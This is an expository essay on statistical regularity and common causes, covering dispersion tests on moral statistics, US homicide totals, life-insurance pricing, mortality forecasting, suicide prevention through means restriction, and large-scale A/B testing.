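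The sex ratio among children who died before the age of about five followed the same pattern, but the ratio at later ages did not. Among Belgians who died between 1841 and 1860, the proportion of males to females had a dispersion ratio close to 1 for most groups of young children, but 4.3 for people in their fifties. In 1847, a year of hunger, 1,468 men died at ages 45 to 50 for every 1,000 women, up from 853 six years earlier. Bad years evidently affected men and women of working age differently.

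For moral statistics, the ratio was usually above 1. The French actuary Émile Dormoy had devised a similar test a few years before Lexis, using average deviations instead of standard deviations. According to Armatte, only the sex ratio at birth came out near 1. In 1885 the English statistician William Guy applied a cruder check to Quetelet's own data and found that the fluctuations far outweighed the regularities.

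The series that came closest to what a constant chance would produce was therefore one in which nobody makes a choice. The rates of acts that people choose, such as crime and marriage, varied more than they would if people chose independently. This is a problem for both Buckle, whose argument required fixed totals, and Nekrasov, whose argument required independent choices.

### Rare events

In *The Law of Small Numbers* (1898), Bortkiewicz collected series with only a few cases a year, including suicides in small groups, fatal accidents and, most famously, Prussian soldiers killed by horse kicks. The yearly counts varied almost exactly as much as independent chance would predict. He seemed to have found the constant chances that Lexis had mostly failed to find.

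The agreement was real, but it had a duller explanation. Let m be the expected number of cases a year, and let v be the SD of the underlying chance as a share of its average. For rare acts, Bortkiewicz's own formula then amounts to

ratio = √(1 + m × v²).

If the chance of an accident varies by 10% from year to year, the ratio is 1.05 with 10 cases a year, which nobody could distinguish from 1 without centuries of data. The ratio is 1.4 with 100 cases and 10 with 10,000. In a small series, chance variation is so large that it hides any common cause. Markov objected that a large ratio was hardly possible in such a small series, and Sheynin reports that Bortkiewicz later said the same but did not think it mattered.

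The formula also explains why a series can pass the test in every part of a country and fail in the whole. In 45 English registration districts, the sex ratio at birth varied about as much as expected by chance. For England as a whole, with some 730,000 births a year, it stayed between 1,035 and 1,047 boys per 1,000 girls from 1859 to 1871, but the dispersion ratio was 1.6. The national figure was much steadier than the local ones, but chance alone would have made it steadier still. Similarly, Buckle's 240 suicides a year were too few to distinguish a constant suicide rate in London from one that varied by 10%.

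Bortkiewicz returned to the subject in 1931 and looked for common causes directly. He compared yearly suicide rates in 40 German states and provinces from 1902 to 1911 and found that they tended to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.38 (0 means no connection and 1 perfect agreement). As a result, the ratio for Germany as a whole was higher than the average for its parts. He did the same for marriages in six cities as far apart as Boston, Rome and Melbourne, which did not share an economy and a government as the German regions did, and found a correlation of about zero.

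A high ratio can also arise without any change in the underlying chance if one event involves several people. Bortkiewicz gave the example of travellers who may all die in the same accident. French courts tried about four people for every three cases from 1826 to 1830, so the accused did not arrive quite independently. But they would have had to arrive in groups of about twelve for this to explain a ratio of 3.4.

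### American homicides since 2019

Modern crime figures cover far larger populations, so common causes have less room to hide. Death certificates collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention give these numbers of homicides:

| Year | Homicides | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19,141 | |
| 2020 | 24,576 | +28% |
| 2021 | 26,031 | +6% |
| 2022 | 24,849 | −5% |
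| 2023 | 22,830 | −8% |

The average is 23,485 and the observed SD is 2,685, which is 17.5 times the SD of 153 that independent chance would give. Some killings have several victims, but if the chance were constant, every incident would need more than 300 victims to produce this much variation. Nearly all of the variation came from causes that many Americans shared, which moved the homicide rate by about 11% around its average.

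The number of murders kept falling after 2023. The FBI, which counts them from police reports, put the drop in 2024 at about 15%, which brought the total back to roughly its pre-pandemic level.

The jump in 2020 occurred in both large cities and rural areas. It coincided with the pandemic, with protests and changes in policing after the murder of George Floyd, and with a surge in gun sales. The test cannot separate these possible causes using five yearly totals. Most people would not have noticed the change in their own lives, since an American's annual chance of being killed rose from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 13,500.

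Buckle believed that murder recurred as regularly as the tides. A forecast that each year's homicide total would match the previous year's would have been wrong by 5% to 9% in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2020 it would have been 5,435 deaths too low, 26 times the typical error from chance alone. Homicide totals stay level only as long as their common causes do, and no one could have told from the 2019 count that those causes were about to change.

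## Life insurance: pricing deaths without knowing who will die

Insurers have staked money on death rates staying steady for more than two centuries. A life insurer promises to pay a fixed sum when a customer dies, while the seller of a life annuity promises a yearly income for as long as someone lives. Both need to know how many people of a given age will die each year, but they don't need to know when any particular customer will die.

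### From burial records to prices

A life table lists how many members of a starting group are still alive at each age. The astronomer Edmond Halley, in *An Estimate of the Degrees of the Mortality of Mankind* (1693), built one from five years of births and burials in Breslau, now Wrocław in Poland. The records gave ages at death, but nobody had counted the living, so Halley assumed that the population was constant and that hardly anyone moved in or out. Everyone who reaches 40 must die later, so in such a city the yearly burials of people over 40 equal the number who turn 40 each year.

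Halley started from 1,238 births a year. His table has 1,000 children in their first year of life, 445 people at age 40 and 436 at 41. So nine of the 445 die within the year, a risk of 2%.

The same columns give the price of an annuity. If L is the number alive at each age and i the interest rate, an income of £1 a year for someone aged x is worth

(L at x+1 ÷ L at x) ÷ (1+i) + (L at x+2 ÷ L at x) ÷ (1+i)² + …

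and so on to the end of the table. Each term is the chance of being alive to collect a payment, discounted for the wait. At 6% interest, Halley valued such an annuity at more than £13 for a young person. The English government was then selling them for about £7, whatever the buyer's age.

Life insurers were slow to charge by age. The Equitable Society, founded in London in 1762, was the first to calculate its premiums from age and a table of deaths. The mathematician James Dodson had worked out the method after an older society refused to insure him because he was over 45. In the 1780s the Equitable adopted a table that the minister and mathematician Richard Price had compiled from burials in Northampton. The table overstated death rates, partly because Price estimated births from baptisms and many of the town's dissenters did not baptise their infants. The Equitable therefore charged too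 much and built up a large surplus.

### A one-year premium

Suppose 10,000 people aged 40 each want £100 paid to their families if they die within a year. At Halley's risk of 2%, the insurer expects 200 deaths and £20,000 in claims, so each customer must pay at least £2. (Interest and office costs are left out here.)

At exactly £2 the insurer would lose money in almost half of all years. The SD of the number of deaths is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. To limit the chance of a loss to about one year in a hundred, the insurer must collect enough for 2.33 SDs above the average, which is 233 deaths. The safety margin shrinks quickly as the number of customers grows:

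| Customers | Expected deaths | SD | Deaths to provide for | Premium for £100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1.4 | 6 | £6.00 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 233 | £2.33 |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 140 | 20,326 | £2.03 |

The margin covers only chance variation in independent deaths. If an epidemic raises everyone's risk by a fifth, the insurer with 10,000 customers should expect 240 claims and has money for 233. The one with a million customers should expect 24,000 and has money for 20,326, a loss of 18% of its premium income. The larger insurer loses a greater share of its income because its size allowed it to charge a smaller margin.

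### Gompertz's law

In 1825 the London actuary Benjamin Gompertz proposed that over most of adult life the risk of dying rises by a constant percentage with each year of age. The death rate at age x is then B × e^(gx), where B sets the level and g the speed of the rise. In rich countries today g is a little under 0.09, so the risk doubles about every eight years. Someone with a 0.2% annual risk at 40 would have a 0.4% risk at 48 and a 6.4% risk at 80.

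Halley's table fits Gompertz's formula badly, because the risk of death in it doesn't double at regular intervals. The yearly risk is 1.0% at age 20, 2.0% at 40 and 4.1% at 60, so it doubles about every 20 years, but then it nearly doubles again by 70. Infections and accidents probably killed so many younger adults in Breslau that ageing made less difference to their risk. In 1860, William Makeham accounted for such deaths by adding a constant to Gompertz's formula.

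An insurer with few customers of a certain age can use the law to estimate their death rate, because the law's two numbers can be estimated from customers of all other ages. The law also allows an error in death rates to be expressed as a difference in age. If the risk of death grows by 9% with each year of age, a 10% fall in death rates at all ages gives everyone the risk of a person slightly more than a year younger.

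### Longer lives and epidemics

Members of the British House of Commons discussed both kinds of common cause in March 1828, when the government was losing money on annuities. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister John Herries reported that yearly deaths in Great Britain had fallen within forty years from one person in 40 to one in 56. He found this gratifying but expensive for the government, which had promised annuitants an income for life. Joseph Hume replied that much of the improvement came from vaccination and other medical advances. He added that the country had been free of great epidemics for thirty years, but that another could still come.

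Death rates kept falling for most of the next two centuries, and forecasters kept expecting the decline to stop. In 1928 the American insurance statistician Louis Dublin put the highest attainable average life expectancy at just under 65 years, a figure women in New Zealand had already passed. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reviewed such limits and found that life expectancy had exceeded one after another. They also found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about three months a year since 1840.

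An annuity seller who ignores a trend like this makes the same mistake on every contract. If death rates fall by 2% a year, a table that was exact on the day of sale overstates them by half after 20 years. A life insurer gains from the same error, as the Equitable did.

Deaths registered in the United States rose 19% in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, from about 2.85 million in 2019 to 3.38 million in 2020. If deaths were independent of one another, chance would typically move the annual total by about 1,700.

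### Forecasting the common cause

Most modern mortality forecasts descend from a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992. *Periodic evaluation of defined-contribution pension fund* (2025), which uses it to estimate how long pension members will live, gives the equation:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the years. The number k(t) represents the common cause, the general level of mortality in year t, and is the same for all ages. The factor b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to k(t).

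The forecaster estimates all three from past deaths, then usually assumes that k will change each year by its average past change plus a random shock. If k falls by 1 a year and b is 0.015 at age 70, the death rate at 70 falls by 1.5% a year and by 14% over a decade. The average change depends only on the first and last values of k, so a forecaster whose data ended in 2020 would have treated part of the pandemic's effect on deaths as a long-term trend. *Periodic evaluation of defined-contribution pension fund* adds temporary jumps to the model for this reason.

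*A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) fitted a model of the Lee-Carter family to French regions for 1990 to 2019, then forecast weekly death rates for 2020 to 2024 using the actual temperatures and flu levels of those years. Even so, deaths among women in the three regions shown went well outside the 95% range during the severe COVID-19 waves, and at ages 70 to 74 they were still outside it after 2022. *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* (2025), which uses different models, also found deaths from March 2020 to 2022 far above its forecasts. Statisticians now use the gap between actual and forecast deaths to measure a pandemic's toll, so the estimate depends somewhat on which model they choose.

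Forecasting the recovery has proved easier. *The long shadow of pandemic* (2026) fitted a model to American death rates by age and cause up to 2023, then forecast 2024 in two ways. Assuming that the pandemic's remaining effect would stay at its 2023 level gave a typical error of about 6% per rate, weighted by deaths. Assuming that it would fade further reduced the error to about 5%.

The long-term trend is harder to forecast because the result depends on which past years the forecaster treats as typical. According to figures in *The long shadow of pandemic*, life expectancy rose by 0.12 years annually from 2000 to 2019, but by only 0.03 from 2010 to 2019. Over 20 years, the first rate would add 2.4 years and the second about seven months. Forecasters had underestimated improvement for generations, but someone extrapolating past gains in 2010 would have overestimated it.

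### Buyers who know more than the table

The second kind of failure can happen without any change in anyone's health. Suppose half of the 10,000 customers have a 1% risk of dying and the other half have a 3% risk. The insurer still expects 200 deaths, and knowing which half each person belongs to would hardly improve that forecast.

If customers know their own risk, the healthy half may decide that £2.33 is a poor bargain and not buy. The insurer then collects £11,650 from the other 5,000 people and should expect to pay out £15,000. Economists call this adverse selection. If the insurer raises the price, the healthiest of the remaining customers may leave too, and the market can keep shrinking in what is known as a death spiral.

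The British annuities discussed in that Commons debate are a common example of bad pricing. Parliament began selling them in 1808 to reduce the national debt and based the price on the Northampton table, with one rate for both sexes. The table predicted deaths too early, so Parliament charged too little for a lifelong income. One member, Monck, pointed out that the Equitable used the same table to price life insurance, so the error that cost the country money was profitable for the insurer.

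The government lost money, though less than some members of Parliament thought. According to Hansard, Lord Althorp said that talk of £100,000 a week was a great exaggeration. The government's actuary, John Finlaison, had estimated the loss at about £95,000 a year. A month later, also according to Hansard, Alderman Waithman complained that Finlaison had predicted the loss, and that the better tables he had promised eight years earlier were still not ready.

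It is less clear how much of the loss came from selection. Rothschild (2007), in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets*, compared the Northampton table with the deaths of the nominees, the people on whose lives the payments depended. Men nominated before 1826 lived an estimated 0.63 years longer than the table implied, and women 1.53 years longer. He attributes the gap to selection because he assumes the table represents the whole population. But the table was faulty from the start and, if Herries was right, also out of date. Part of the gap for women must also come from the table's use of the same death rates for both sexes.

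The new prices of 1829 allow a better test, because Finlaison calculated them from the deaths of the early nominees, separately for men and women. Rothschild found that the ordinary nominees up to 1850 lived longer than Finlaison's tables predicted, men by about a year and women by four months. Falling death rates may explain some of this, but they can't easily explain the results of the speculators, who were allowed to buy annuities on the lives of strangers and looked for healthy old men. Finlaison's table predicted that their nominees aged 73 to 84 would live about 5.2 more years, but they lived about 6.5. Those aged 85 and over were predicted to live less than two more years but lived about 3.6.

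The speculators had found the weakest part of the table, the death rates at very old ages. Under the old rules, annuities paid no more for nominees over 75 than for those aged 75, so hardly anyone had nominated the very old. Finlaison had to estimate death rates at 85 from people who had joined when much younger. Rothschild repeats a Victorian account of speculators who searched the countryside for robust old men with valid birth certificates and paid local surgeons and pastors to keep them healthy.

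The story holds up, but it has three causes that nobody can now separate: a bad mortality table, longer lives and selection. There is little sign of a death spiral. The number of women nominated fell only from about 268 a year before 1826 to 241 afterwards, although the price of nominating them had risen considerably. In Rothschild's model of such a market, the outcome depends on how much people's chances of survival differ. With one range of chances, 99% of people still buy at the final price, but with a slightly wider range only about 1% do.

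An insurer can protect itself by asking about age, smoking and illness, or by covering everyone in a group, such as all of a company's employees, so that individuals don't choose whether to be insured. It needs to know only those facts about individuals that they could otherwise use to buy insurance for less than their risk warrants.

### Predicting individual deaths

Some researchers have tried to predict which individuals will die. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers. They turned each person's jobs, income, addresses and hospital diagnoses from 2008 to 2015 into a sequence of symbols, similar to the text given to a language model. The model was used to predict who among 2.3 million people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years of 1 January 2016.

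Newspapers reported that life2vec, a model that predicts deaths, was 78.8% accurate. According to an FAQ from the Social Complexity Lab (2023), the Danish group behind the model, more than 95% of the people tested survived, so predicting survival for everybody would have been right over 95% of the time. The 78.8% comes from a test that gives deaths and survivals equal weight, as if 50,000 of the 100,000 people tested had died. A coin toss would score 50% on that test.

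If 5,000 of 100,000 people will die, and the model is right about 78.8% of those who die and 78.8% of those who survive, it will correctly predict 3,940 deaths but also wrongly predict 20,140. Only about one in six of the predicted deaths will occur, and the share is lower still if fewer than 5% of the population die.

That is still much better than age and sex alone, which scored 55.5% on the same test, according to the supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*. An older type of neural network scored 77.8% with the same records, so most of the improvement came from the data. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at the five deaths closest to the group with the lowest predicted risk. Two were from accidents, two from cancer and one from a heart attack.

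Michael Ludkovski, who works on actuarial science, told Scientific American (*Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*) that he had trouble interpreting the results, because actuaries assign people a risk and don't sort them into dead and alive. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* (Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues, 2024) came closer to what an actuary would want, using up to 50 years of records on all 5.4 million residents to estimate each person's risk of dying in 2020. In random pairs of one person who died and one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the person who died 94.4% of the time. With age and sex alone, the figure was 89.7%.

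The 5% of Finns with the highest estimated risk of death accounted for 69.5% of all deaths, yet 83% of that group survived the year. Deaths from disease were much easier to predict than those from accidents and violence.

Later models predict disease as well as death. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) estimates each person's future rates of over 1,000 diseases. Accuracy drops as predictions reach further ahead. *Deep sequence learning with multi-task supervision for scalable population health monitoring* (2026) cites a model of this type whose score on the same kind of paired comparison fell from 76% to 70% for predictions ten years ahead. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) found that births are also hard to foresee, even from full population registers.

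The Finnish model was especially good at identifying people who died of COVID-19, scoring 95.6%, although its training data ended before the disease appeared. The virus killed mostly people who were already old or ill, and the model had learned to recognize them. An insurer could not have used those records at the end of 2019 to predict the pandemic or its death toll.

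## Suicide rates and restrictions on access to means

Forty years after Buckle described London's yearly suicides as the result of an irresistible law, the French sociologist Émile Durkheim offered a more careful explanation of why suicide rates are so steady. In *Le Suicide* (1897) he argued that every society has a "particular aptitude" for suicide at each moment in its history, which he measured by dividing the number of suicides by the population. He considered this rate a fact about the society that only other social facts could explain, and he left the explanation of individual deaths to psychologists.

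### Durkheim's explanation

Durkheim explained suicide rates mainly by integration, the strength of people's ties to a church, a family or a nation. Protestant countries had higher rates than Catholic ones, although both churches forbade suicide. He thought the rates were higher because Protestants shared fewer beliefs and practices. He also blamed anomie, a breakdown of the social rules that limit people's desires to what they can attain. Anomie would explain why suicides rose during sudden economic booms as well as slumps.

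Durkheim's analysis of marriage in *Suicide* starts from a calculation by the statistician Bertillon. In France in the 1860s there were 173 suicides per million unmarried people over 16 and 154.5 per million married people, a ratio of 112 to 100. But married people were older on average, and suicide was more common at older ages, so age alone would have produced a ratio of 69 to 100. Unmarried people therefore had about 112/69, or 1.6, times the suicide rate of married people of the same age.

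Married people may have lower suicide rates than unmarried people because healthier people are more likely to marry. Durkheim replied that the gap should then be widest between 30 and 40, when nearly everyone who was going to marry had done so. Among French men it was widest at 25 to 30, but it hardly narrowed after that until they were past 80, so his reply is weaker than he made it sound.

Durkheim also objected to Quetelet's average man. France had about 150 suicides a year per million people, so by Quetelet's method the average person had a propensity of 0.00015. Durkheim argued that this number is only the chance that someone picked at random from the population will die by suicide within the year, and that it doesn't show that everyone is slightly inclined to suicide.

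Durkheim's own theory had a different flaw, which was to infer a collective force from a steady total. People who die by suicide mostly act alone and know nothing of one another, yet their number stays about the same. Durkheim concluded in *Suicide* that a collective force must be acting on all of them, and that "the moral constitution of society establishes the contingent of voluntary deaths". A steady total does not require such a force, just as it did not require Buckle's irresistible law. The differences in suicide rates between religions and between married and single people were better evidence for his theory.

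Durkheim thought that the causes of suicide were unrelated to the choice of method. If he was right, and if social conditions determine the suicide rate, then removing one method should leave the rate unchanged.

### Predicting individual suicides

Durkheim remarked that some people withstand terrible misfortunes while others die by suicide after slight troubles. Researchers have since tried to tell these people apart, with little success. In 2017 Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies that had followed people over time. According to *Suicide risk assessment*, a later review, they found that prediction had not improved in 50 years and that any single risk factor predicted only slightly better than chance. The review adds that this result has limited relevance to clinical practice because no therapist would rely on one or two factors.

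Machine-learning models can combine hundreds of factors. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records. On average, the models for suicide flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide and correctly cleared 95% of those who did not. The review concluded that they were no better than older risk questionnaires.

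A test that clears 95% of people correctly may sound useful, but suicide is rare. Let p be the share of people who will die by suicide within a year. The share of alarms that are correct is then

0.45p ÷ (0.45p + 0.05(1 − p)).

With the yearly rates that Spittal and colleagues use for three groups, a million people in each would give these results:

| Group | Suicides in a year | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
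|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 100 | 45 | 49,995 | 0.09% |
| After psychiatric hospital | 5,000 | 2,250 | 49,750 | 4.3% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm | 20,000 | 9,000 | 49,000 | 15.5% |

In the general population, the test would miss 55 of the 100 people who die by suicide and raise about 1,100 false alarms for each one it finds. Even if a test found all 100 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. But the suicide rate alone is enough to forecast a total of 100 deaths, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the deaths are independent.

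Suicide attempts are much more common than suicide deaths, so alarms about attempts are more often correct. The best model in *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* (2026) identified 30% of the adolescents who attempted suicide, and 27% of its alarms were correct. It scored 86.7% on the same kind of paired comparison used for the Finnish mortality model, while logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, scored 86.4%.

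The people these models flag are at higher risk. In the general-population example, they are nine times as likely as the average person to die by suicide. But a hospital that helped only flagged patients would miss more than half of those who later die by suicide. Spittal and colleagues recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer them all aftercare.

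### Britain's household gas

Until the 1960s the gas piped into British homes was poisonous, and it was involved in a large share of the country's suicides. Over the next decade or so, suppliers replaced it with much safer gas. Every connected household received the new supply, so the change reached people at risk without anyone having to identify them.

Clark and Mayhew (1988) report in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* that suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975. They call the decline unexpected. Suicides were still rising in most other European countries, and if suicides were independent events, chance would typically change a count of this size by only about 75.

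Nobody ran an experiment, so something other than safer gas might have caused the fall in suicides. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that suicides by gas declined in every age group and in both sexes as the supply became safer. He doubted that better psychiatric services or the work of voluntary organisations could explain this pattern.

Unemployment in Britain rose between 1962 and 1971, but total suicides fell, although the two had previously risen together. Kreitman and Platt (1984), in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, found that suicides by means other than domestic gas still rose and fell with unemployment, with a correlation of 0.88 between 1955 and 1980. The link between suicide and the economy apparently persisted, but the safer gas still lowered the total.

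This is hard for Durkheim's theory to explain. Changing the gas supply did not strengthen anyone's ties to church or family, yet the suicide rate fell by about a third. He could have replied that as many people as before were driven towards suicide and fewer of them died, but he had set out to explain the rate of deaths.

### Pesticide bans in Sri Lanka

In 1995 Sri Lanka had the highest suicide rate in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people. By 2005 the rate was 24, according to *Prospective policy analysis*. Most of the deaths involved pesticides, and the government had restricted some of the most dangerous ones. It had also adopted a national prevention strategy and improved medical treatment, so the decline can't be attributed to the bans alone. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* concludes that the bans probably contributed to the decline among young men and older women, but that young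 women may need other kinds of help as well.

The effect of a later round of bans, phased in between 2008 and 2011, is easier to isolate. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (2017) reports that the overall suicide rate fell from 18.3 per 100,000 in 2011 to 14.3 in 2015. The rate of pesticide suicides halved, from 8.5 to 4.2, while the rate by other means rose only from 9.9 to 10.1. Pesticide suicides in 2015 were an estimated 937 below the trend from before the bans, with a 95% range of 574 to 1,389.

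The benefit of a pesticide ban depends on which products it covers. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, studied nearly 80,000 hospital patients. After bans on highly hazardous pesticides, a smaller share of the patients had taken pesticides and fewer of those who took them died, but bans on less toxic products did not help.

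### Did people turn to other means?

The simplest forecast of such a measure uses the same subtraction that Poisson made for French juries. It removes the deaths that the measure prevents and assumes that everything else stays as it was. For Britain, the figures come from *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (2021):

| Place and period | Change in total if only the restricted means had changed | Actual change in total |
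|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1962–63 to 1970–71 | −36% | −33% |
| Sri Lanka, 2011 to 2015 | −23% | −21% |
| Scotland, 1962 to 1975 | −44% | −10% |
| Northern Ireland, 1964 to 1988 | −38% | +79% |

The subtraction works well for England and Wales and for Sri Lanka, but badly for Scotland and Northern Ireland. In Scotland, a rise in suicides by other means offset about three-quarters of the fall in gas suicides. Some of this rise was probably substitution (people turning to another method), but some might have happened anyway, as it did in countries that had not changed their gas. The yearly totals can't separate the two. In Northern Ireland, the total fell until 1973 and then rose during a period of civil conflict. The suicide rate nearly doubled while gas suicides nearly disappeared.

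Substitution also differed between groups. In England and Wales, Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, found that a rise in one other method partly offset the fall among women and younger men, with only a modest rise among older men. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), an overview of 20 reviews of many kinds of restriction, reports that among the countries that made household gas safer, suicides by other means rose in eight, fell in two and did not change in three. It finds that several kinds of restriction work, including bans on highly hazardous pesticides, but rates 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality.

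Restricting access to a method of suicide can save lives because many people don't switch to another. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* (2011) explains that suicidal crises are usually short, so a delay can get someone through the most dangerous period. Even among people who do switch, more will survive if the most lethal means are out of reach.

There is good evidence that restricting access to means can lower a national suicide rate, but forecasts of how far the rate will fall are much less reliable. They depend on how many people will switch to another method and how the rate of suicide by other methods will otherwise change. Forecasters can't infer either from the share of suicides that involve the restricted means.

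### Small risks and large numbers

In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) gave a general account of why such measures can work. He distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing sick people with healthy ones would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would cause most of the cases, but it would not explain why one person fell ill and another did not.

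Real data show almost the same pattern, in which a cause predicts poorly who will die but accounts for nearly all of the deaths. In a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job grade together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in lung cancer deaths, because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Yet *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) reports that 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

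Rose compared two ways of preventing disease: finding and treating the people in most danger (a high-risk strategy) and trying to lower everyone's risk (a population strategy). A population strategy can prevent more cases because so many people are at low or moderate risk. In figures he cited on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk, 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all babies and therefore 51% of those with the condition. Mothers of 40 and over had a much higher risk but only 13% of the cases.

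If doctors gave the 50,040 people flagged by the suicide test a treatment that cut their risk by a fifth, they would prevent 9 of the 100 suicides. A measure that cut everyone's risk by a tenth would prevent 10, with no test and no false alarms. The measure does not have to help everyone equally. Safer gas presumably prevented suicides in a few households and made no difference to most.

Rose called the main drawback the prevention paradox, because a measure that does a population much good "offers little to each participating individual". The fall in Sri Lanka's suicide rate between 2011 and 2015 amounts to one fewer death a year for every 25,000 people, and nobody can say whose life was saved. People have little reason to change their habits for such a small benefit. Safer gas and pesticide bans avoided this problem because they did not depend on millions of people deciding to cooperate.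 *Controlling the obesity pandemic* (2022) adds that measures that rely on people changing their behavior may leave much of the health gap between rich and poor in place.

Small harms can also cancel small benefits. Rose's example was a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people in a trial than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 a year. In the suicide example, a measure that prevented 10 deaths in a million people would do no good overall if it also killed 10. Rose therefore thought it safer to remove a harmful exposure than to give everybody something new, and he wanted stronger evidence of safety for anything new.

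A population strategy has less of an advantage when most cases occur in a small group that doctors can identify and treat. The Finnish mortality model, for example, identified a small group in which most deaths occurred. The high-risk strategy may also be the only one available when nobody knows what drives the rate or how to change it. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) argues for using both, since a safer environment does not replace care for someone in crisis.

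## A/B tests at search engines and in ChatGPT

Internet companies can give almost any product change to a random group of users and withhold it from the rest, which would have been hard to do with safer gas in British homes. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year. Many of these test very mild ways of shifting aggregate behavior, such as changing the color of a link or the shape of a button.

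### One test from start to finish

In May 2025 the website of SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park, had square buttons, and Kohavi and colleagues wanted to know whether rounded ones would get more clicks. They decided in advance to measure the share of visitors who clicked on any button, and wanted the test to be able to detect a relative change of 0.5%, such as a rise from 50% to 50.25%. They calculated that this would take six weeks.

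Software assigned each visitor at random to one version, and by the end 1,448,041 people had seen square buttons and 1,448,066 had seen round ones. An analyst checks these two numbers first, because a lopsided split means the assignment went wrong. When the foundation behind Wikipedia tested rounded corners on a donation box, it estimated an effect of −15%, which its staff found hard to believe. A statistician discovered that a bug had let the rounded version's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%.

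At SeaWorld, 47.13% of visitors who saw square buttons clicked, compared with 47.21% of those who saw round ones. The standard error of the difference was about 0.06 percentage points, so the gap was 1.3 standard errors. A result is conventionally called statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, a threshold that 5% of tests would exceed by chance if the changes had no effect. The test therefore gave no good evidence that rounding helps, and it made a relative gain of more than about 0.4% unlikely, so a company with other ideas to try would leave the buttons alone.

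### How many users a test needs

Let σ be the SD of the outcome between users, and Δ the smallest difference worth detecting. With n users in each group, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting Δ, it has to be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/Δ² ≈ 16σ²/Δ².

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, recommend using this rule before any test begins. Suppose that 5% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the owner wants to detect a relative rise of 1%, from 5% to 5.05%. Then σ² is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, and Δ is 0.0005, so the test needs about 3 million users in each group. Detecting a relative rise of 10% would take about 30,000 per group, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of Δ.

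In *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, Amir Najmi of Google describes companies that run such services as "data-rich but information-poor". Purchases and comments are rare, so each visit carries very little information about how often they happen. By contrast, eight men and eight women are enough to show that the sexes differ in average height.

Raising a 5% purchase rate by 1%, to 5.05%, is a change of 0.002 SDs, roughly a hundredth of the 0.2 SDs that psychologists call a small effect. But a change this small can still be valuable. In *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2013) put the value of 1% more revenue at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, at $10 million a year in the United States. Najmi adds that an online service spends almost nothing to serve one more user, so 1% more activity can increase profit by a much larger percentage.

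### The headline nobody wanted to test

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested a different way of displaying ad headlines on Bing. An engineer could have built it in a few days, but it was one of hundreds of ideas, and the program managers gave it a low priority. More than six months later, an engineer saw how little code it required and launched an A/B test.

Within hours, revenue was so high that it set off an automatic alert for results too good to be true. Such alerts usually point to a bug, but this one did not. The new headlines raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without hurting the main measures of user experience. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) calls it the best revenue-generating idea in Bing's history.

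Microsoft also made the opposite mistake, spending more than $25 million to add a pane of Facebook and Twitter content to Bing's search results. The pane had a negligible effect on engagement and revenue.

Mistakes like these are normal. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* collects the share of tested ideas that improved the outcome they were meant to improve:

| Company | Ideas that worked | Apparent successes that are false |
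|---|---|---|
| Microsoft as a whole | 33% | 6% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% |

The companies may count successes differently, so the first column is only a rough guide. The second column is calculated from the first. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good and 900 do nothing. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a good idea, the company finds about 80 of them. About 2.5% of the useless ideas also look significantly good by chance, which adds 22 or 23 false successes. So about 22% of the apparent successes are false, even though every test was large enough to detect most good ideas.

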